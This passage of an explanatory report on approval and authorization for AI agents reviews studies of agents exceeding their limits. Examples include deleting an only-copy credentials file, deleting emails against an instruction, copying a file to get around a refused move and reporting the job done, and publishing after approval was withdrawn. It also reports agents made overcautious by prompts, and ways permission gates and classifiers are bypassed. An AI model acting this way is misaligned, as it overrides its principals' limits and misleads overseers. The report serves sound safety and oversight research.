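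Zhao and colleagues gave the earlier agents an extra instruction to act only within what the user's words authorized, and to ask if more than one record fitted. This helped when the search counted two records, cutting the share of runs in which the agents acted from 54 to 9 per cent. But it also made some agents too cautious. With the instruction, 16 of the 36 acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record fitted and there was nothing to ask about.

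Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer, with the same name and zip code as the real one, to a set of simulated retail conversations. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without first questioning whether they had the right account. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. If a billing agent suspended the wrong customer's account this way, the manager could restore access with a click, but neither she nor the agent would know about the mistake.

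Changing the lookup tool solved this problem. The new version asked for the customer's street address and returned an account only if the address matched, so agents could not change the wrong account as long as the customer gave the right address. The agents completed 66.5 per cent of tasks with it, compared with 66.0 per cent when only one customer had that name.

### When overstepping would do little harm

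The lenient view would be safer if agents exceeded their authorization only when little was at stake. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of out-of-authorization actions gives a rough idea of whether they do. The researchers ran its 286 tasks on four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and runs it in a loop. The agent did something outside its authorization in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6 per cent for the worst. Every task could be completed without exceeding the agent's authorization.

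For 91 of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues made a matching version with the same instruction and unauthorized action, but changed the value or sensitivity of what the action affected. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when the action would do direct harm and in 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often when the action would do direct harm, in 17.9 per cent of runs against 24.4.

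Harmless actions aren't the same as reversible ones. A comment on a website may harm nobody but be impossible to take back once people have read it, and a bank transfer can be harmful even if the bank later returns the money. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate rates for reversible actions, or for milder steps such as archiving, holding and drafting. Still, the small difference gives little reason to expect that an agent permitted to take low-stakes steps will notice when the stakes have risen.

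In 87 further pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under everyday pressures, such as an urgent item next to the assigned work, compared with 17.6 per cent when someone had planted malicious instructions. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent.

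The same agent could also behave differently from one attempt to the next. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. Agents completed the task within authorization in 75.7 per cent of individual runs, but they did so in all three runs for only 63.6 per cent of agent-task pairs. A manager who finds one night's suspensions sensible therefore learns less than she might think about whether the next night's will be.

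These rates probably undercount overstepping, because the judges looked only for particular actions listed in advance for each task. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it works unattended all night.

### Coding agents and unstated limits

Programming agents nearly always have a reversible route, since a file is as easy to move as to delete. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four programming agents on a scenario in which a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, but another, .env.old, is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it. In one run, Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

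All four agents could run ordinary file commands, so they could have moved the doubtful files to another folder and let the user decide. The agents that deleted the passwords may not have seen any reason for caution, and an agent won't look for a milder version of an action it doesn't doubt.

Qu and colleagues also tested how much it matters whether the user spells out the limits. They wrote 76 scenarios in two forms, identical except that one had a section headed "Scope of consent". They ran both forms in Claude Code with three models and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized.

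| Model running in Claude Code | With the statement of scope | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording of the request, the number of distracting files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 points instead of 17.1. When Qu and colleagues regenerated the small set with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6 per cent instead of 21.1. They also switched off the checks that normally pause an agent to ask for permission, so the figures measure what agents attempt when nothing blocks them.

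If the effect holds for other kinds of agent, the billing manager could reduce the risk by adding a sentence on whether her rule about closing accounts covers suspending them. But as Qu and colleagues point out, a prompt that states the scope isn't a pure test of good judgment. An agent can match its actions against a list of what is allowed without working out what the user would want. The manager can't list every milder step in advance, so the agent would sometimes still have to work out what she would want.

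*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, searched for situations in which agents overstep. It ran four programming agents with five models each, 500 times per combination. Its software recorded which kinds of scenario had most often led an agent to overstep, chose those more often, and added small nudges to the requests or files. The agents overstepped in 19.5 per cent of the 10,000 runs. The similarity to Zhang and colleagues' 19.2 per cent means nothing, because *SNARE* was designed to provoke failures. It also counted every unrequested file that an agent added or removed, including ones the user might not have minded.

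The two coding benchmarks gave different results on which product is safest. The open-source agent OpenHands had the lowest rates of overstepping of the four products in the first benchmark and the highest average rate in the second. With Sonnet 4.6, it overstepped in 1.1 per cent of runs in the first and 42.8 per cent in the second. The benchmarks differed in their scenarios, scoring and some settings, so a company couldn't safely use either one to pick an agent to leave unsupervised.

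One scenario in *SNARE* shows how a draft can have effects of its own. A user asks an agent to write a script that will move data from an old database to a new one. The agent could in good faith call the script a draft, because nothing happens to the data until someone runs it. But all four programming agents copied live credentials into the files they wrote, when the script could have referred to them by name. Anyone who can open the script can now read the credentials, and deleting it later won't undo the exposure if someone has already read them.

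### A rule with an approval exception

The manager's rule forbids closing accounts unless she approves. A study of agents' memory suggests that models may follow rules with such exceptions less reliably than absolute ones.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, stored two contradictory company policies in an agent's memory, one of which the company had withdrawn. They asked nine models to choose between a safe action and an unsafe one that only the withdrawn policy allowed. In two of the memory set-ups they tested, a search returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one first, without showing the models which was current. In these set-ups, the models chose the unsafe action in 43 per cent of 1,620 trials. They never chose it when a filter removed the withdrawn policy from the search results.

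In five of the nine scenarios, the model's instructions also contained a rule against the unsafe action. Four of these rules were absolute, and models broke them in 4.6 per cent of trials overall. The fifth forbade deleting backups without written approval from the company's chief information security officer. Nobody had given that approval, but models broke the rule in 46.1 per cent of trials.

The exception may not be the reason. The withdrawn policy on backups was also the only one of the five that claimed to take precedence over other rules, and Shen and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the two features. The scenarios also involved different actions. The absolute rules forbade actions such as deleting audit logs or skipping a login check, which models may have learned to refuse regardless of their instructions. A test of whether exceptions weaken rules would need to compare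 the backup rule with and without its exception, keeping everything else the same. The models also had no milder option, such as disconnecting the backups until the security officer replied.

Another part of the study bears more directly on provisional steps. When a model had chosen the unsafe action, Shen and colleagues saved its decision in memory as a current record. They then gave a new agent a related task and filtered out the withdrawn policy. The new agent still chose the unsafe action in 71.6 per cent of 356 runs, because the filter did not remove a decision recorded as current. The rate was 7.5 per cent when the memory system itself selected what to keep, because it stored few of the decisions.

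The billing agent's suspension could affect the customer after it ends in the same way. Suppose the agent notes that it "suspended the account for fraud", and she regains access at nine. If the note stays in her record, another agent may treat the fraud as established next month and refuse her a refund. Fully reversing the suspension would require correcting the note as well as restoring her login.

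A second AI agent might not catch the mistake either. Shen and colleagues had a reviewing agent answer its own question about the policy from the same memory, without seeing the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action and saved its decision, the reviewer also chose it 96.3 per cent of the time. Even when the first agent had saved nothing, the reviewer chose the unsafe action 81.7 per cent of the time, because its search also brought up the withdrawn policy. An AI supervisor for the billing agent would need evidence from outside the billing agent's own notes.

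### Summer Yue's inbox

Agents also lose track of limits outside experiments. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, publicly described asking OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She had told it not to act until she approved. By her account, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages. It continued after she told it from her phone to stop, and she had to run to her computer to halt it.

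Yue explained that the inbox was too large for the agent to keep the whole conversation in view. The software compressed the earlier part into a summary, which left out her instruction to wait. Zhang and colleagues list this kind of failure among the pressures on agents, where a large volume of ordinary material crowds out an early detail that sets the limits of the task.

Yue had asked only for a preparatory list of suggestions. But the agent could already delete, and only a sentence in the conversation kept it from doing so. This is one person's report, so it doesn't show how often this happens, only that a provisional arrangement can fail even when the instruction is clear and the agent has followed it before. A billing agent that promises to lift a suspension at nine could lose the promise in the same way, and the customer would stay locked out.

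### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether agents can correctly judge for themselves if a step is provisional, and the evidence they do provide is mostly discouraging. Earlier agents acted more readily when a tool's actions were described as reversible, but they often did not mention the doubts that might have led someone to reverse those actions. The newest models might do better, since they consistently investigated visible warnings, but nobody has reported testing them with a reversible action of this kind. For now, a company has better grounds for deciding in advance which steps count as provisional than for leaving that decision to the agent.

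A more direct experiment would give agents the same gated task with and without a provisional route. In the billing case, every agent would be given the rule about closing accounts, see signs of fraud and have a manager who doesn't answer. Half of the runs would offer only tools for closing the account and messaging the manager. The other half would also offer a tool for suspending the account.

If agents can suspend an account, some might do so instead of closing it, but others might do so when they would otherwise have waited. Suppose that, in 100 runs without the suspension tool, agents close the account 10 times and wait 90 times. With the tool, they close it twice, suspend it 48 times and wait 50 times. Closures fall by 80 per cent, but the number of customers who lose service rises from 10 to 50.

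If half of the customers are genuine, and a closure costs a genuine customer $1,000 and a night's suspension $200, then the first group of runs costs genuine customers $5,000. The second costs them $5,800, of which $4,800 comes from suspensions. The suspensions might still be worthwhile if they stop enough fraud, but an experiment that counted only closures would make the new tool look clearly better.

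Other versions could vary whether the manager has allowed suspensions, forbidden them or said nothing about them. If agents suspended accounts about as often when she had said nothing as when she had allowed it, they would be treating her silence as permission.

The experiment could also vary what a suspension does, to test whether agents can recognise a provisional step. In some runs the customer would have a payroll due at six, and in others nothing would be due before nine. The suspension tool would have the same description in both, calling the action reversible. The agent would need to be able to look up when payroll was due, or it couldn't tell the two situations apart. An agent that checked this and suspended the account less often when payroll was due at six would be judging the effect of the suspension. One that suspended equally often in both would probably be relying on the tool's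 description.

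## Whether asking for approval more often protects the principal

If a company can't rely on an agent to judge which steps are provisional, it could make the agent ask about all of them. That would mean many more requests, and a request protects the manager only if the person who reads it would stop a bad step.

### How often people stop a dangerous action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

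Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had rejected. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers' own code was not at risk. Some of the decline could also come from people who click quickly, since they reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use, among sessions its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual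 approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People have done better in other tests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that attempted 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests even when they saw only a short description. Both tests were short and bad requests were common, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad request among dozens of routine prompts.

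The wording of a prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 80 of these to users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 to prompts that showed a command without its effects on the files. (Some reports involved both.)

### What an extra request buys

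Extra approval requests can make the important ones less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending more actions for review can let more harm through. The result doesn't come from an experiment on people, but Anthropic's figures allow a similar calculation for the billing company.

Suppose a night supervisor receives 10 requests to close accounts and should refuse one. If she catches 17 per cent of bad requests and a wrongful closure costs $1,000, her review saves $170 on average. Now suppose the agent must also ask about 90 lesser steps, nine of them bad, and the requests arrive in random order. If she catches 17 per cent of bad requests in the first 50 and 5 per cent in the rest, she catches 11 per cent on average, and her review of closures saves $110 instead of $170.

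The supervisor will catch about one of the nine bad lesser steps, so the extra requests make up the missing $60 only if a bad step costs more than about $61. If each request also takes $2 of her time, that threshold rises to about $242. A wrongly archived email would rarely cost that much. A mistaken suspension that costs a genuine customer $200 falls between the two thresholds, so whether the requests are worth sending depends on how busy the supervisor is.

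### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of requests for single actions but 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just mean asking for a revision. Most single actions are also harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, uses a second agent to review actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewing agent refused seven. If it judged them correctly, a perfectly attentive person would also have approved about 99 per cent of the 720.

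Even so, a plan gives the billing manager a better chance to think. In the afternoon, she could review the whole sequence: a refund hold, calls to the on-call staff, and a suspension if no one answers within fifteen minutes. She would see how the steps combine, which she would not see from separate prompts at 2 a.m. She could also remove the suspension and keep the rest.

However, people may approve a plan without reviewing it carefully. For *Waypoint* (2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed 10 software practitioners. Five said they had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because someone could reverse the work later or because they expected to inspect the result. One lost half an hour during deployment after skipping a section of a plan. Describing a suspension as "reversible" in the plan might therefore make the manager read that line less carefully.

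Practitioners also told Felder and colleagues that agents sometimes depart from an accepted plan, and that an agent could explain a requirement correctly and then leave it out of the work. So if the manager approves a suspension to begin after fifteen minutes, software needs to check that the fifteen minutes have passed. Felder and colleagues built a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions and lets reviewers challenge them one by one. In a test with 16 developers, people felt more in control but took longer to review their plans.

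Yan's experiment shows another way that advance approval can fail. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than a group that was asked to approve each action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the other group.

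Yan can't say why, because some participants joined the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, and people saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. But if a manager's plan requires her approval before anyone is suspended, she still has to make the same decision at 2 a.m. She can settle it in advance only by permitting suspensions under stated conditions or forbidding them.

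### What automatic checks miss

An automatic check doesn't get tired, but it can miss actions that go too far, which matters especially for provisional versions. In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far while trying to help. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

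In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but read an earlier approval too broadly, accepting what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence". A provisional version of an action usually has plenty of this evidence, such as the manager's approval of a refund hold or her general instruction to deal with fraud. An action unlike anything she has approved, such as sending the customer list to a stranger, has less. The classifier might therefore miss more than 17 per cent of unauthorized suspensions, though Anthropic hasn't measured this.

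In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with deliberately vague requests. It let through 81 per cent of actions that exceeded the user's intended scope. Some of these actions never reached the classifier because the agent made the change by editing project files, but the classifier also missed 70 per cent of the out-of-scope actions that did reach it. Anthropic's error rate was much lower, at 17 per cent, and Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their harder set of tasks.

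*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The automatic checkers approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output, so no checker could have reliably enforced them. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying to delete only her own.

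When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the scope and resubmitted the same actions, the checkers missed between 8 and 26 per cent and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In the billing case, a sentence specifying whether "closing" includes suspending might therefore reduce both kinds of mistake. But Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's answer key, and a manager writing her own would probably leave something out.

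Some of the remaining mistakes involve reversibility. Codex's checker rates an action's risk separately from how well the user has authorized it. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and medium-risk, but approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned reversibility, limited scope or small scale. It blocked all 46 actions that it rated as poorly authorized and high-risk.

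In effect, the checker applied the lenient view, though no one had chosen it for these tasks. It could also identify a suspension as unauthorized but approve it because the manager could lift it in the morning. A company that wants agents to have separate permission for suspensions would need to make the checker block any suspension without it, whatever the risk rating.

### When agents consult the principal

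Agents that ask questions exceed their authorization less often. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, agents consulted the principal before finishing in about a third of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 21.6 per cent of the others. After adjustment for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were about 40 per cent lower in runs with a consultation.

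This is an association, because the agents chose when to ask. An agent that notices a limit may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it, so forcing a less attentive agent to ask might not help as much. Timing also matters. In 313 runs, an agent overstepped and asked at least one question. In 214 of them, every question came after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it.

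The principal in these tests was also a language model, and it followed a nearly fixed script. It answered whenever the agent contacted it and had instructions to refuse any proposal outside the task. Real people may be asleep, change their minds or approve things without reading them. Zhang and colleagues therefore want studies with real principals before anyone treats the lower rate as a benefit of asking. Their result supports letting the billing agent ask when it is unsure, but doesn't show that making the agent ask about every step would protect the manager.

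### The cost of waiting

Evidence on how long agents wait comes mostly from programming. In the sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analyses, 92.3 per cent of the time passed while the agent waited for a person. That figure includes sessions people left open for days. Counting at most an hour of each wait lowers the share to 64.3 per cent. Half of the waits lasted less than about 1.4 minutes, but one in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. These figures cover every pause between a person's requests, including time spent thinking about what to do next, so they don't measure approval delays alone.

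Long waits matter most in an emergency. If an intruder is taking $10 a minute, a 1.4-minute wait costs $14 and a 20.6-minute wait costs $206. A company that plans around its supervisor's typical response time will underestimate the loss when the supervisor is slow to respond. It would do better to set a deadline and name a second person to call if the supervisor hasn't answered by then.

Many jobs can wait, though. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes 20 deployed systems in detail, of which only five needed to respond in real time and seven included human review without tight deadlines. The strict view is easy to follow when a delay does almost no harm, as is usually the case if an agent asks in the evening to archive old emails and does it the next day.

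When an agent often stops to wait for approval, people may also remove the approval requirement. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users give Codex full access or write very broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that begins with "python". Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. A manager who receives forty harmless requests a night might tell the agent to stop asking, and lose the chance to review an important one.

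Automatic review can reduce the number of interruptions. In OpenAI's sample, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals, so only three of the original 720 cases were left for the user. The billing company could use a similar check to filter out weak requests before they reach the supervisor. The company would still have to decide whether the check may approve a suspension or only refuse one.

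### Careless approval and unnecessary approval

Careless reviewing isn't a reason for an agent to act without approval, even if reviewers approve almost everything and approval seems pointless. If a bank's staff sign loan forms without reading them, the bank needs better reviews, and its clerks still can't lend money on their own authority.

The company can check whether its reviews work. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an agent has more autonomy than its official settings suggest if reviewers approve its actions as a formality. Tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject proposals can help reveal this. The company can also plant proposals that contain an error and use software to block them before they take effect. For example, the billing company could occasionally send its supervisor a request to suspend a customer whose records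 show nothing unusual. If she approves it, the company should send her fewer requests or give her better information.

A high approval rate can also mean people agree. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although the task hadn't asked for this. Some may have approved it without thinking, but others may have wanted the call. Yan counts the call as overreach because it went beyond the task, but a person who understands the request and approves it has authorized the call.

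A supervisor who has approved forty suspensions, most of them without reading them, has not authorized the forty-first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so they aren't evidence that a user wants the same decision made for them in future.

The agent needs approval for any decision the manager has reserved for herself, however carefully she reads requests. If she finds she can't review suspensions properly, she can give that decision to a supervisor or permit suspensions in advance under fixed conditions, but the agent can't make that change for her.

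## How a permission system can express the rule

If the manager permits suspensions under fixed conditions, or forbids them, she depends on software to apply her decision at 2 a.m. Under any of the three views, her rule will fail if the software checks a command's name instead of its effect, or checks one request and carries out another.

### Gates on commands and gates on effects

The simplest gate looks for particular commands. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) examined public rules for Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, and found that 437 of 468 rules against shell commands worked by matching the command's text. Such a rule fails when another command has the same effect. A rule against "close account" wouldn't stop the billing agent from deleting the customer's only login or setting her subscription to expire tonight.

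In one test, a user asked an agent to put a customer list in a folder that an outside company collects every night. Company policy forbade this, but the rule covered only the command for moving files. In 21 of their 40 runs, two of the three models copied the file instead, so the rule did not apply. The third model tried to move the file, was refused and stopped in all 10 runs. When the refusal also contained a routine troubleshooting tip about another tool, the same model copied the file in 9 of 10 runs and told the user the job was done.

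A gate on effects covers every tool that can make the change the company wants to control. With such a rule, the list didn't reach the folder in any of 60 runs, although the agents kept trying. Lian and colleagues also want a refusal to cover the effect for the rest of the session, so the agent can't get the same result with a different tool. In simulated tests of four models, agents carried out 63 per cent of the high-risk actions the software had refused. Removing the tips from refusals cut this to 18 per cent, and a memory of refused effects cut it to zero. The agents still recovered from real technical faults about as often as before. But in these tests the software was told how to recognise each effect, which a company would have to work out for itself.

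For the billing company, the effect could be a customer losing the use of an account. Each view then becomes a short rule:

- **Same approval:** any request with this effect needs the manager's approval, however brief the loss.
- **Less approval if reversible:** the request needs her approval only if nobody could restore access quickly, or if the expected loss exceeds a set sum.
- **A permission of its own:** the software refuses the request unless the manager has permitted that particular step and her conditions hold.

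The rules differ most when the company has overlooked something. Suppose it adds a "pause account" tool and nobody records that pausing an account also cancels payroll. Under the lenient rule, the tool looks harmless and the agent may use it. Under the strict rule, the agent needs approval only if someone has recorded that the tool blocks logins. Under the third rule, the agent can't use the tool until the manager permits it.

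The agent should also have the rule in its instructions. Yang and colleagues gave three programming agents 128 tasks each, and 91 of the 384 runs ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated the tasks with a sentence stating what they were allowed to change, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

### Preparing and committing

The billing agent holds the credentials to close and suspend accounts, so it could ignore an approval screen altogether. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, give the credential to a separate program instead. The agent can prepare whatever it likes, such as a closure form or a suspension that ends at nine, but only the other program can make it take effect. That program first checks four things:

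1. The steps that led to the request included the required approval.
2. The decision was based on the version of the policy and the records that the system fixed at the start.
3. The request is exactly what the approver accepted, including any changes she made.
4. If the decision reuses an earlier approval or relies on a standing rule, that approval or rule fits this case.

Chen and colleagues set a similar condition for a whole task *T* in Cordon:

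commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) and staged(*E*) and recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*C* combines what the user currently wants, the authority she has given the agent, and company policy. *E* is the set of outside effects, which must still be pending. *W* and *D* are the local changes, which the system must be able to undo.

A company that takes the strict view needs nothing further, since the manager commits what the agent prepares. The lenient view needs a standing rule that lets some requests skip review. Bindschaedler and colleagues would require whoever writes such a rule to state which cases it covers, what the automatic checks look for, what they would miss and how to reverse the action. For example, a rule that accepts documentation changes automatically might apply only to listed files. This is much more demanding than labelling suspensions "reversible", because the rule would have to state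 that the checks can't tell a traveller from an intruder and that nobody can undo a missed payroll.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing its records from 271,035 traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that a system could keep such records, but they didn't compare the design with a working approval process. They also point out that programming agents usually run with access to the user's own credentials, and the design gives no protection while they have that access.

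### Five kinds of evidence

An approval may no longer be valid by the time the agent uses it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval hadn't covered, such as running an approved command in a different directory. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, someone rewrote an approved script before the product ran it.

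Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which the system checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible operation that produces the effect. The check can require up to five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it must show | For a suspension at 2:15 a.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Someone with authority permits this exact effect and hasn't withdrawn the permission | The manager's written permission covers suspending this account until nine |
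| Premises | The facts behind the permission are still true | The foreign login, new card and refund request are on record, and the customer hasn't phoned to explain them |
| Dependencies | Whatever had to happen first has happened | The agent has called the on-call staff, and fifteen minutes have passed |
| Binding | The request matches the permitted effect | The command names this account and ends at nine |
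| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has stopped the agent or taken over the case |

A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't matter, but it always needs a grant and a binding.

All of the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose a supervisor approves a suspension at 2:05. At 2:10 the customer phones, and her call changes the account record. A colleague approves a suspension based on the new record but then withdraws it. The 2:05 approval is still in force, but its facts are out of date. A program that checked each kind of evidence separately could combine the grant from the 2:05 approval with the facts from the withdrawn one and suspend the account, even though no approval still in force reflects the call.

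Santos-Grueiro, whose example of the same problem involves a support ticket, requires a single approval to pass every check, rather than letting different approvals pass different checks. In logical notation, the rule is ∃*J* ∀*k* rather than ∀*k* ∃*J*, where *J* is an approval and *k* is a kind of evidence. Santos-Grueiro proved that this rule excludes such mixtures if the people and services supplying the evidence are honest and each approval has a unique identifier.

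The premises should name only the facts that matter. In one test, five models each grouped two changes that a person had approved for the same version of a ticket. The first change created a new version, so the system refused the second every time. A refund hold could likewise cancel the approval for a suspension if that approval depended on the whole account record staying unchanged.

Telling the agent about a change helps a lot, but not enough to replace the check. In another test, with 36 runs per model, something the agent's authority depended on changed partway through each run. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none, but Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, still did so in 10. A notice also can't help if it arrives after the agent has acted.

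### A refused release

Santos-Grueiro also tested what agents do when a software release loses its approval. Each agent fixed a bug in Requests, a widely used Python library, tested the fix and published it. Separate grants covered staging, where developers try out software before releasing it, and production, the version that users receive. In some runs, the owner withdrew the production grant without notice after the agent had read it.

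GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed a total of 12 of these runs under each kind of check. The agents published to production without permission in all 12 runs when the release service checked the code but not the grant, and in none when it checked both. After the refusal, they published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. None had checked whether the grant was still valid before trying to publish, although they had a command for this. Two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing anything, so their results are little evidence of how they respond to a refusal.

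After a refusal, the agents turned to staging, a provisional version of a release. Publishing there had a different effect from publishing to production, and the owner had separately authorized it. Copying the customer list after being refused permission to move it was similar, but copying had the effect the company had forbidden. The agents kept the staging grant when they lost the production grant, but it didn't authorize them to publish to production. If the owner had withdrawn both grants, the agents would have had no authority to publish anywhere, even if someone could easily have removed the fix from staging afterwards.

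The test therefore applies the view that a provisional action needs its own permission, although Santos-Grueiro presents this as a security rule rather than a position on provisional actions. The test doesn't show that agents can find permitted alternatives on their own, because their instructions were to use staging if they lost approval for production. The billing manager could similarly tell her agent what it may do when it can't get approval to close an account.

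### What the approver sees

An approval is worth little if the approver has been misled about the request. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that creates the approval screen from the stored request instead of the agent's description. After approval, the gateway carries out only that request.

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to her boss, and the agent adds a hidden recipient. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models whether to approve the email. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's screen. Across 23 attacks, the gateway's screen raised the refusal rate from 30 to 98 per cent. It also led the models to refuse 16 per cent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The researchers haven't tested the screen on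 people.

The gateway also lets an approver tick "allow similar" to permit later requests up to a limit. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who accepts 30 per cent of requests without reading them. Attacks that tried to reuse an approval for a new recipient succeeded 30 per cent of the time without this option and 70 per cent with it, because one careless click could authorize several actions. This is another reason for the billing manager to write any standing permission during the day.

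Even an accurate screen may leave out consequences. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what the user has authorized and what each permission depends on. If a traveller has set a limit of $100, her permission covers an $80 fare. But if an agent uses her non-refundable $500 certificate to pay for a $348 fare, she loses the remaining $152. The system requires her to approve that loss separately, even if she has approved the payment.

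In tests with three models on simulated airline and retail tasks, the system reduced runs with an unsafe change from 75 to 8 out of 492. When Wang and colleagues removed the separate approval of consequences, unsafe airline runs rose from 6 to 18 out of 150. The system can request approval only for consequences that a developer has specified.

If a developer had set account suspensions to stop payroll too, the manager's permission to suspend accounts wouldn't automatically cover a missed payroll. She could approve the missed payroll as well, or let payroll run during the suspension if nobody has changed it since before the suspicious login. If payroll runs, the suspension still blocks the intruder's login and the customer's staff get paid.

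Their system also withdraws only the permissions that a change affects. If a traveller changes one passenger's date, the agent needs new approval for that passenger's flight but not for the other passenger's. Similarly, if the manager shortened a suspension, her approval of a refund hold would remain valid.

### Honouring a rejection

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) test whether rejected work stops and whether approved work gets done. They count a rejected effect as a breach even if someone later reverses it, so if the manager has said not to suspend a customer, a two-minute suspension is a breach. Their rule doesn't cover what the agent may do when nobody has answered.

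On the first test, three models carried out no rejected actions in 300 cases and completed 293 of 300 approved requests. The software around agents was less reliable. Deng and colleagues examined 59 public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, and four carried out the action after the reviewer chose "Reject". Three of these never checked the reviewer's answer, and the fourth recorded the rejection as "Approved". In another test, the researchers approved a bank transfer, withdrew the approval and approved a different transfer. Agno, a framework for building agents, still made the withdrawn transfer in all 12 runs.

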